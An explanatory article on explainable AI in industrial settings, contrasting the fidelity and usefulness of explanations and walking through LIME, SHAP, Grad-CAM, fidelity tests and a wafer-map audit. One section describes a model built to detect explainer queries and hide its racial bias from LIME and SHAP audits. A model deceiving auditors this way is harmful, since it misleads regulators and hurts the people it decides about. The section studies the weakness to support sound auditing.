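# Faithful and Useful Explanations in Industrial AI: Why They Can Come Apart

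## Two ways to judge an explanation of an industrial AI system

Industrial AI is the use of machine-learning models in factories, process plants and transport operations to inspect products, predict equipment failures and recommend machine settings. Many of these models are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. They are called black boxes because nobody can tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people understandable accounts of a model's outputs, and an explainer is a method or program that produces one.

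One can judge an explanation by how accurately it reflects what the model did or by whether the person who receives it makes better decisions. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the other, and the two require different tests.

### Three systems and the people who use them

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, that copied the real job of visual defect inspection. Workers had about ten seconds to look at a photograph of each printed circuit board and approve or reject it. They also had a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a missing, wrong or faulty component. As an explanation of the score, some workers also saw a heatmap that coloured the regions where the board seemed to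 deviate from a faultless one.

Trains on the Porto metro in Portugal carry an air production unit that, among other things, opens and closes the doors. The trains have no backup unit, and *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) counts the air production unit among the equipment most responsible for cancelled trips. In *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025) used readings taken every second by sixteen sensors to predict failures. They aimed to raise an alarm two hours before the low-pressure warning on the train's control panel, early enough to take the train off the line safely. Their model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. The system raises the alarm when the autoencoder reproduces new readings badly for long enough. The explanation is a short rule, for instance that the airflow exceeded 16.05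 cubic metres an hour at some point in a half-hour.

Other systems recommend process settings. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that crushes ore between two counter-rotating rolls. An optimiser, a program that searches for the settings that come closest to the production targets, recommends a hydraulic pressure and a roll speed, and the operator decides whether to apply them. In one scenario, the optimiser lowered its recommended pressure from 125 to 122 bar when the targets changed to ten tonnes an hour less throughput and a slightly coarser product. The explanation attributed a decrease of about 3.5 bar to the coarser product target and an increase of about 0.5 bar to coarser incoming ore.

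Several people may read the explanation of the same output. The end user is the person who acts on the output at work. An operator or inspector has to accept or overrule it, often within seconds. A maintenance technician has to decide which part to open first. A process engineer wants to know whether a recommended setting makes physical sense and stays within the equipment's limits. A data scientist uses the explanation to find faults in the model or its training data, and an auditor uses it to check whether the system meets a stated requirement. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the audience also widens over a system's life, from data scientists and domain experts during development to include regulators, auditors and the people whom the decisions affect.

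These readers differ in available time and background. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, pointed out that someone making a decision while a plant is running has little time to understand an explanation, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. In a manufacturing study, *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), developers gave text explanations higher and more uniform ratings than workers did. Some workers had trouble with specialist terms that the text didn't explain, and participants asked for a short summary at the top.

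### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A person can follow the calculation from input to output in a small decision tree, a linear regression or a short list of rules, so the model itself serves as the explanation. A deep neural network needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training.

The distinction is less clear in practice. The Porto rules look like a readable model, but the autoencoder raises the alarms, and Jakobs and colleagues learned the rules from those alarms afterwards. The autoencoder's error covers every sensor channel it receives, so a rule about airflow alone can match every alarm without being the calculation that produced them.

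A readable model also needs readable inputs. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) also uses data from the Porto metro. Its system turns each signal into averages, standard deviations, quartiles and Fourier transforms (which break a signal down into its frequencies), then passes these to the classifier. A technician who thinks in terms of valves and leaks probably can't follow a decision through such quantities, though a data scientist can. The system adds explanations in words and pictures for both audiences.

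The common forms of explanation are these:

- A feature attribution gives each input, such as a sensor reading, a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for computing one.
- A heatmap colours the regions of an image that, according to the explainer, drove the output.
- A counterfactual describes a changed input that would have led to a different output: with the oil ten degrees cooler, no alarm.
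- An example-based explanation shows a similar or typical case, perhaps an earlier pump failure with the same vibration pattern.
- A text explanation gives the account in sentences.

Designers often combine them. Darm and colleagues computed feature attributions from the optimiser and had a language model turn the numbers into a short narrative. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) pairs a circuit-board heatmap with a text on how to read it. The text includes a warning that the colours show where the model found an anomaly, but not why it arose or what type of defect it is.

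### Four properties that people confuse

Fidelity, which much of the literature calls "faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on this distinction for models that process language and complained that many researchers blur it. For example, a program that learns to write explanations from human-written examples will tend to produce sentences that sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's calculation. They concluded that people cannot judge fidelity by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. A reader's approval therefore measures plausibility rather than fidelity.

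Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating fidelity as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two must diverge for some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They wanted fidelity judged by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs, but did not settle how to measure it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether the explanation helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Other tests exist, and according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation can pass one test and fail another. A factory that buys an explainer with "proven" fidelity should ask which criterion the vendor used.

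An explanation is useful if people who receive it do their task better than they would with the model's output alone, with fewer errors, in less time or at lower cost. The comparison is with the output alone because a good model may help its users without any explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of user studies, makes a related distinction between measures of the explanation itself, such as fidelity, and measures of its effect on users, such as task performance.

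An explanation is actionable if it points to something its particular user can check, change or decide. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) finds that feature attributions make sense to data scientists but rarely give factory-floor operators anything to act on. In its example, a system that monitors workers' fatigue, SHAP identified the movement of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors. A dashboard showed physiological signs and a fatigue score, but nothing turned them into an instruction for a workstation. The Porto rules have a similar gap. The rule for an air leak is a maximum airflow above 16.05, and the rule for an oil leak is a maximum airflow above 16.18, so a technician learns that the airflow was abnormal but not which leak to look for. An explanation can also be actionable without being useful, for example if it clearly directs the technician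 to the wrong valve.

An explanation can be faithful in the strictest sense and still not be useful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined text classifiers in which one part highlights some words and the other decides from those words alone. The highlights are therefore a true record of what the decision rested on. But the first part may encode the answer in their position, highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for the other, and then the reader learns nothing from the words themselves. To check for this, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlights. For one model, on film reviews, this classifier recovered the decision 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This does not prove that the model relied on the positions, but the usual definition of fidelity does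 not rule that out.

A standards body has drawn much the same line. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand them.
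- Explanation accuracy: the reasons correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough.

"Explanation accuracy" is close to fidelity. In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision, since a model may reject a sound circuit board and the explanation may still correctly describe how it did so. "Meaningful" covers only part of usefulness, because an inspector can understand a heatmap and still make the same mistakes as before. Phillips and colleagues also expect the two principles to conflict, because a detailed account of the processing may be hard for its audience to use, and a brief, clear one leaves things out.

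### How people explain, and how to test an explanation

Research on human explanation helps make sense of that tension. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. They are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. In Miller's example, a user asks why a program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and the answer is that the animal in the image has eight legs rather than six. Explanations are selective because people expect one or two causes out of many, and social because the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to know already. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

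The ore-crushing explanation is contrastive by design, since it divides up the difference between an old setting and a new one. Selection is harder because the problem has 22 input features and the operator probably wants to hear about two. Leaving out the other twenty makes the explanation easier to use but a less complete record of the calculation. Whether the easier explanation is worth the lost detail depends on the user. This has to be tested, because Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what lay users will find useful.

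Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation uses real users, the real task, real data and the operation's own measure of success. For example, inspectors examine actual boards, and researchers count the defects they miss. Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few features the explanation contains. It takes the fewest resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. They say the test should match the claim, so a claim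 that an explanation helps technicians with a particular job should be tested in an experiment on that job or a closely related one.

### Four combinations

If fidelity and usefulness are separate properties, all four combinations should occur, though the evidence for them is uneven. In the Siemens experiment, Senoner and colleagues measured usefulness through task performance, but the case for the heatmap's fidelity rests on its construction as a map of deviations from a faultless board. For the ore-crushing machine, the evidence about fidelity is stronger than the evidence about usefulness. Darm and colleagues derived attributions from the optimiser, and for nearly all inputs the results correlated above 0.99 with those of a slower standard method. The evidence that raw values did not help practitioners comes from informal comments by three experts.

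The table's example of an explanation with low fidelity and high usefulness is invented. It follows a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a heatmap over text marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this heatmap because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with correct outputs.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) provides the remaining case. In this study of chocolate-bar inspection, a box on the image explained the AI's decision. The researchers were especially interested in misplaced boxes, which wrongly explain a correct decision. On a real production line, such a box would be ambiguous. If the model had reacted to the undamaged chocolate inside it, the box would have high fidelity, and the model would have been right by luck.

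| | Useful to the recipient | Not useful to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher fidelity** | A heatmap marks where a circuit board deviates from a faultless one. Workers who saw it beside the quality score found more defects than workers who saw the score alone (Senoner and colleagues). | Raw SHAP values accurately divide up a change in roller pressure. Practitioners who did not know the method found them unhelpful (Darm and colleagues). |
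| **Lower fidelity** | Invented example: a heatmap puts neat patches on components when the quality score is right and random specks on bare board when it is wrong. Inspectors learn to overrule the score when they see specks, though neither pattern reflects the model's calculation. | The AI correctly rejects a chocolate bar, but the box that should explain the decision is in the wrong place and draws the inspector away from the fault. |

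## How explainers work and how fidelity is measured

LIME and SHAP compute feature attributions by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Grad-CAM, a common method for producing heatmaps, uses values from inside the network. Each method simplifies the model in a different way. Fidelity tests also involve simplifications, so a good score needs the same careful interpretation as a heatmap.

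A small invented model makes the differences visible. It estimates the risk that a machine will fail from vibration (v), temperature (t) and load (l):

Risk = 0.10 + 0.30v + 0.10t + 0.40vl

Each input is 1 when it is high and 0 when it is normal, and removing an input means setting it to 0. With all three inputs high, the risk is 0.90. The last term is an interaction, so a high load adds 0.40 only if vibration is also high.

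### LIME: a linear model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain one output, LIME takes four steps:

1. It splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
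2. It makes many variants, often thousands, by switching off random selections of parts, and runs the model on each. In an image, a switched-off patch turns grey.
3. It weights each variant by its closeness to the original, with π = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the two, and the width σ determines how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. It picks a limited number of parts and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

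The fit makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the original model, g is the linear one, z is a variant and z′ is the list of parts present in it. For sensor readings and other tables of numbers, LIME can add random noise to the values instead of switching them off.

The linear model may fit badly even close to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring the fit on the variants and showing the user the result. The choice of parts can also hide the real reason for a prediction. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", which no single patch can explain. A factory inspection model that reacts to the lighting of the whole photograph would present the same problem.

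The coefficients also depend on the width σ, which the developer chooses, even when the risk model stays the same. Suppose LIME runs the risk model once on each of the eight combinations of inputs and keeps all three inputs in the explanation. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.50 for vibration, 0.20 for load and 0.10 for temperature. The linear model then predicts a risk of 0.80 for the case being explained, although the risk model's output is 0.90. As σ shrinks, the nearest variants dominate the fit and the coefficients approach 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10.

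Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to random variation in the samples drawn in step 2. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should know about. Two runs on the same alarm may give a technician different explanations.

### SHAP: sharing out the output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from cooperative game theory. Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a baseline output for which no input is known. With M inputs, the share of input i is:

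φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorial term is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when input i becomes known, over all orders.

In the risk model, vibration adds 0.30 if it joins before load and 0.70 if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so vibration's value is the average, 0.50. Load adds nothing if it joins before vibration and 0.40 if it joins after, so its value is 0.20. Temperature always adds 0.10. The three values sum to 0.80, which is the difference between the output of 0.90 and the baseline of 0.10.

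Lundberg and Lee call this exact match local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing input gets zero, and an input never gets a smaller number when its contribution to the model grows. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three, which is why the equally weighted linear model above was 0.10 short.

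SHAP values that add up to the correct total still don't show how much the risk would change if one input changed. Load's 0.20 is half of an interaction effect, which SHAP splits evenly between load and vibration. Returning the load to normal would lower the risk by 0.40 if vibration stayed high, but wouldn't lower it at all if vibration were normal.

In practice, SHAP also has to approximate, because the exact calculation needs an output for every subset of inputs, or about 4.2 million for the ore-crushing machine's 22 inputs. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an exact method that stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values with a weighted linear regression like LIME's, but takes its weights from the Shapley formula.

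SHAP also approximates the effect of leaving out an input. Most models cannot run with a sensor reading left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a background dataset. Lundberg and Lee simplified this step by assuming that the inputs are independent and, optionally, that the model is linear. Sensors on one machine are rarely independent, and two versions of SHAP handle correlated sensors differently. The background data also affects the result because it sets the baseline from which SHAP measures every contribution.

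### Grad-CAM: a heatmap from inside the network

Many inspection systems use convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) turns these grids into a heatmap for a chosen class, such as "missing component".

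Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of feature map Aᵏ, which is the rate at which the score changes when that cell changes slightly. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of the map to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ

It then adds up the maps with these weights, sets negative results to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image:

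Heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The procedure needs only one run forward through the network and part of a run backward, so it takes far less computation than thousands of queries.

These simplifications reduce fidelity. Averaging discards information about where in a map the gradient was large. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network because it treats the later layers as if they responded in proportion to their input. Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class. The grid is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which may be larger than the missing component. The heatmap's soft edges come from enlarging this grid.

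Engineers often choose between such methods by eye. In *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, Elion, Tabti and Budynek compared heatmaps on photographs of metal castings and steel strip. For convolutional networks, they recommended Grad-CAM over occlusion, which covers each region of the image in turn and records how the model's confidence changes. Grad-CAM took about 89 milliseconds per casting, compared with 160 for occlusion, and marked tighter areas in the examples they examined. Speed and tighter marking are reasonable grounds for choosing a method in a preliminary study, but they do not show whether the model used the marked pixels.

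### Removing inputs in order of importance

The deletion test removes parts of the input from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation correctly identifies what the model relied on, the output should fall quickly. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the parts in the same order, so a larger area is better.

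In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed this pair of tests for image explanations because they distrusted comparisons with regions that people had marked. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a faithful heatmap would mark the road, but a comparison with a box around the car would count that as a mistake.

Three explanations of the risk model illustrate which rankings of its inputs score well on the tests. The first ranks the inputs by their Shapley values, with vibration first, then load, then temperature. The second swaps load and temperature. The third ranks temperature first, then load, then vibration, and an engineer who suspects overheating might find it the most plausible. The scores use the trapezoid rule with three equal steps, so each step contributes the average of the model's outputs before and after an input is removed.

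| Claimed order of importance | Risk after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, l, t (Shapley order) | 0.90, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.567 |
| v, t, l | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.267 | 0.467 |
| t, l, v (plausible order) | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.567 | 0.300 |

The deletion test gives the plausible ordering the worst score of all six possible orders, but it also ranks v-t-l above the Shapley order. Once vibration is removed, load has no effect, so removing temperature next lowers the output sooner. A Shapley value averages an input's effect over all orders, while a deletion score depends on a single order. The insertion test ranks the Shapley order first. All of these results are calculated correctly, and they differ because each measure defines importance differently.

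A deletion score means little without reference points from the same model. In this example, no order can score below 0.267 and a random order averages 0.41, so 0.30 is a good score. The same score might be poor for a different model.

A heatmap's sharpness can also affect its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found on a thousand photographs that sharper maps scored better on deletion and more spread-out maps scored better on insertion. It favors deletion because that test starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black image unlike anything in the data. *TimeREISE* (2022) applied both tests to time series, the form most sensor data takes, and started insertion from average values. Noisy, spiky attributions did well on insertion in that study, which doesn't fit the pattern for photographs.

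Whoever runs the test also has to choose what replaces the removed pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value rather than blurring, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because shapes pasted onto a plain background can create false evidence. For example, an oval piece of any picture may look like a balloon. Both methods give the model images unlike those it was trained on, so its output may change because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone.

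### Randomised weights and known answers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests explainers that produce heatmaps, also called saliency maps, rather than individual explanations. It replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the model learned. In the paper's simplest example, the model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the explanation is its gradient, (w₁, w₂), so new weights always produce a new explanation. In a deep network, the test randomises either one layer at a time or a growing number of layers. A second test retrains the model on shuffled labels.

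The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods known for crisp detail, failed. An edge detector shows how this can happen. It would draw neat outlines around every component on a circuit board, and the picture might look convincing, even though the detector has no connection to the inspection model.

Passing the randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing it. An explainer that reversed the Shapley order would give t-l-v for the risk model, the worst order in the deletion test. It would still pass the randomisation test, because its list would change along with the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which still uses the randomisation test, overinterprets a pass. It takes low similarity between heatmaps before and after randomisation as a sign that the marked regions are the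 ones the model uses.

The test's result also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects in one image, for example a shape and a digit, and trained models to label the image by only one of them. A good heatmap should mark the object that determines the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks, so its earlier failure was partly due to the data.

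The two-object images are a test against synthetic ground truth, in which researchers construct the data or the model so that they know the right explanation in advance. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used this method to check the fidelity metrics themselves. They trained decision trees on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree reaches its output by testing one pixel after another, so they took the pixels it tested as the true explanation and weighted them by the criterion the tree uses to choose its splits. They then applied four metrics to these explanations for 2,000 further images.

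None of the four metrics gave the perfect score the researchers expected. On images with a black background, two metrics for which 1 is perfect averaged 0.79 and 0.78, while a third, a relative of the deletion test, averaged 0.22. On images with patterned backgrounds, the first two fell to 0.30 and 0.49. The fourth metric, for which 0 is perfect, rose from an average of 6 to about 86 million. Removing pixels often means turning them black, which changes a patterned image much more than one with a black background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

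Part of that conclusion rests on a questionable standard. In the risk model, even the best possible order may not reach the ideal end of the scale, and the splitting criterion is only one way of assigning importance to pixels. The disagreement among the metrics and the effect of the background are harder to dismiss. Since then, researchers have mostly stopped looking for one trustworthy number and have examined how scores depend on the model, the explainer and the way inputs are removed.

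### A model built to deceive its explainers

LIME and SHAP depend on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how someone could exploit this. In their scenario, a company wants to use a discriminatory model, and a regulator may query the model but not look inside it. They built the model from three parts:

- a biased classifier, f, that decides by race or gender alone;
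- an innocent classifier, ψ, that decides by something unrelated to race or gender;
- a detector that tells real records from altered ones.

To train the detector, they altered real records in the way LIME or SHAP would and taught a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to recognise the results. The finished model works like this:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

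Real people therefore get the biased decision. The explainer mostly collects outputs of the innocent classifier and reports the unrelated feature as the reason.

One of the datasets, COMPAS, covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. When ψ used a single unrelated feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case. SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive, but the attack still moved importance away from race in 84% of cases. With two unrelated features, the figure dropped to 67%, because SHAP's values must add up to the output, so they tend to spread over several inputs. The deceptive models kept most of their bias. On COMPAS, the model built against LIME made the same decisions as the biased classifier in every test case, and the one built against SHAP did so in 91%.

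The attack works only if the detector is good enough. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, passed 0.8. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) re-examines the attack and proposes a defence.

A factory that buys a closed model and checks it with LIME or SHAP is in the regulator's position. Deliberate deception is probably rare in maintenance software, but the weakness also affects models built with no intent to deceive. These models still produce outputs for combinations of readings that never occur, such as a high motor current on a stopped machine. An explainer that uses such combinations partly describes behaviour that no technician will ever see.

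### An audit of wafer-map classifiers

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, May 2026) is the most detailed test of these problems on industrial data. It studies classifiers for wafer maps. A wafer is a disc of silicon that carries many chips, and the map shows which chips are defective. The defects may form a ring, a scratch or a cluster in the centre, and the classifier names the pattern. The dataset, WM-811K, has 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes, and about 85% of the maps show no defect pattern.

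Jia and colleagues tested whether an explainer has higher fidelity when it reads the mechanism the model itself uses. They compared four neural networks. ResNet18 (with added attention modules) and DenseNet121 are convolutional. ViT-Tiny is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses numbers called attention weights to control how information passes between patches. Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but it produces a spatial grid of features, as a convolutional network does.

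The researchers used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all twelve layers, to explain ViT-Tiny's predictions, and Grad-CAM for the other three networks. They trained every network three times from different random starting points. They kept all wafers from one production lot in the same part of the data, so that no network could do better on a test wafer by having trained on others from its lot. They computed deletion scores on 198 test maps per training run, 22 from each class, and removed pixels by setting them to zero, the value of the empty background.

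The controls were a random ordering of the pixels and RISE, the explainer that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the deletion test. RISE masks random parts of the image, runs the model on each masked version and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model confident. It works on any image classifier but needed 4,000 model runs per image here, so it suits an offline audit better than a production line.

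| Network and its explainer | Classification (macro-F1, higher is better) | Deletion score, own explainer | Random order | RISE | Own explainer, blur instead of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

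The first two columns of numbers cover all three training runs, and the others cover one run per network. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the nine classes.

ViT-Tiny scored 0.211 with its own explainer, against 0.432 to 0.525 for the other three. Grad-CAM did no better than a random order of pixels for the two convolutional networks. These networks were also the two best classifiers, so high accuracy did not guarantee a faithful heatmap. ResNet18's heatmaps showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner whatever the wafer looked like. The blob seemed to vary with the defect when it was laid over the wafer map, because the wafer's own pattern showed through.

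The gap seems to come from the explainers rather than the networks. With RISE, all four networks scored between 0.09 and 0.13, and Grad-CAM applied to ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about as badly as on the convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny was the weakest classifier, so Jia and colleagues also checked whether weak classification itself might produce good scores. On 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, ViT-Tiny still had the best score by a wide margin. RISE's lead calls for some caution because RISE hides pixels by dimming them towards zero, much as the test removes them by setting them to zero.

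The researchers then replaced the removed pixels with a blurred version of the image. ViT-Tiny's score rose to 0.693, and ResNet18, whose heatmap was no better than chance in the original test, had the best score at 0.559. Jia and colleagues think that blurring leaves a compact cluster of defective chips partly visible, which penalises a heatmap that located the cluster precisely. Petsiuk and colleagues had avoided blur in their deletion test for a similar reason. Zero is a more natural replacement value for wafer maps because it represents background. Still, someone who ran only the blur test would have picked a different explainer. The blur test did not include RISE, so RISE's lead may not hold under blurring either.

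The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products ranging from leather to metal nuts. Among the networks' own explainers, ResNet18 with Grad-CAM had the best score, 0.413, and ViT-Tiny had the worst, 0.770. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used it. Yet ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects that people had outlined, so an inspector would probably have found them the most plausible even though they had the lowest measured fidelity.

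Jia and colleagues state several limits:

- Setting chips in the middle of a wafer to zero creates patterns that don't occur in production, so the scores support only comparisons under the same procedure.
- Each network had a single explainer of its own, and three training runs are few.
- The features that might explain Attention Rollout's lead, such as direct access to the attention weights and finer spatial detail, occur together in these networks, and additional tests separated them only roughly.
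- The MVTec AD study used one training run per network, started from networks already trained on other photographs, and did not tune RISE fully.

They therefore don't claim a general ranking of explainers. In their view, a fidelity score applies only to a particular combination of model, explainer and removal method.

### Training a model for plausible explanations

If a heatmap marks the wrong place, one possible remedy is explanation-guided learning, which trains the model until the heatmap marks the right place. Inspectors could outline the defects in the training images, and the training could penalise any heatmap that marks areas outside the outlines. This method minimises the usual classification error plus λ times the mismatch between the model's explanation and the human outline, where λ sets how much the outline counts.

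In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (November 2026) tested whether this changes what the model relies on. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, clues that predict the label in training but have nothing to do with the garment. The three shortcuts were a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with a type of garment, and a tint over the whole image. Because they had added the shortcuts themselves, they could remove them at test time and see how much the model depended on them.

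Some versions of the training pushed the explanation towards the garment. They raised the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut improved by at most 1.6 points. Another version instead trained the model on additional images that showed only the garment. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and worked best when masking the background removed the shortcut, as with the square. Masking could not remove a tint, because the tint also covered the garment.

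Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity with a test related to the deletion test, using six explainers that included LIME and SHAP. Pushing the explanation towards the garment improved fidelity in some settings, mainly for gradient-based explainers, but much less consistently than it improved plausibility. Training on garment-only images often lowered the convolutional network's fidelity scores. When the background was strongly predictive, this training made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, yet all six explainers scored worse. A transformer's fidelity improved more often, though no training method was best in every setting.

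The benchmark is synthetic, and the training used only one kind of explanation as its target, so real defects and other targets could give different results. A lower fidelity score also doesn't always mean a worse model. In one setting with the coloured square, combining the training methods made the model more accurate and shifted both its behaviour and its explanations towards the garment. Fidelity fell, apparently because the explanations had shifted further than the behaviour. Before that training, a faithful heatmap could mark the square in the corner. On a production line, such a heatmap would look implausible, but it would show an engineer that the model was relying on a marker instead of the part.

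## How usefulness to users is measured

Fidelity tests need only a model and an explainer, but usefulness tests also need people, and researchers have to decide what those people should do and what to record. The table lists the common measures from weakest to strongest, using circuit-board inspection as the example. Stronger measures come closer to showing whether an explanation improves people's work.

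| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust ratings | Do inspectors like the heatmap and trust the system? | Whether they make better decisions |
| Predicting the model's output | Can inspectors guess which boards the model will reject? | Whether they use the explanation when they have their own job to do |
| Decision accuracy | How many boards do inspectors judge correctly? | Whether they catch the model's mistakes |
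| Correct reliance | Do inspectors accept the model's output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? | How much time they need and what each kind of error costs |
| Operational cost and time | What do the remaining errors and the inspection time cost the factory? | Effects that appear only after weeks of use |

### Satisfaction and trust ratings

Ratings take the least effort to collect. After using a system, people rate how satisfied they were with its explanations or how much they trust it, often on a scale from 1 to 7. However, an explanation without content can get the same ratings as a good one.

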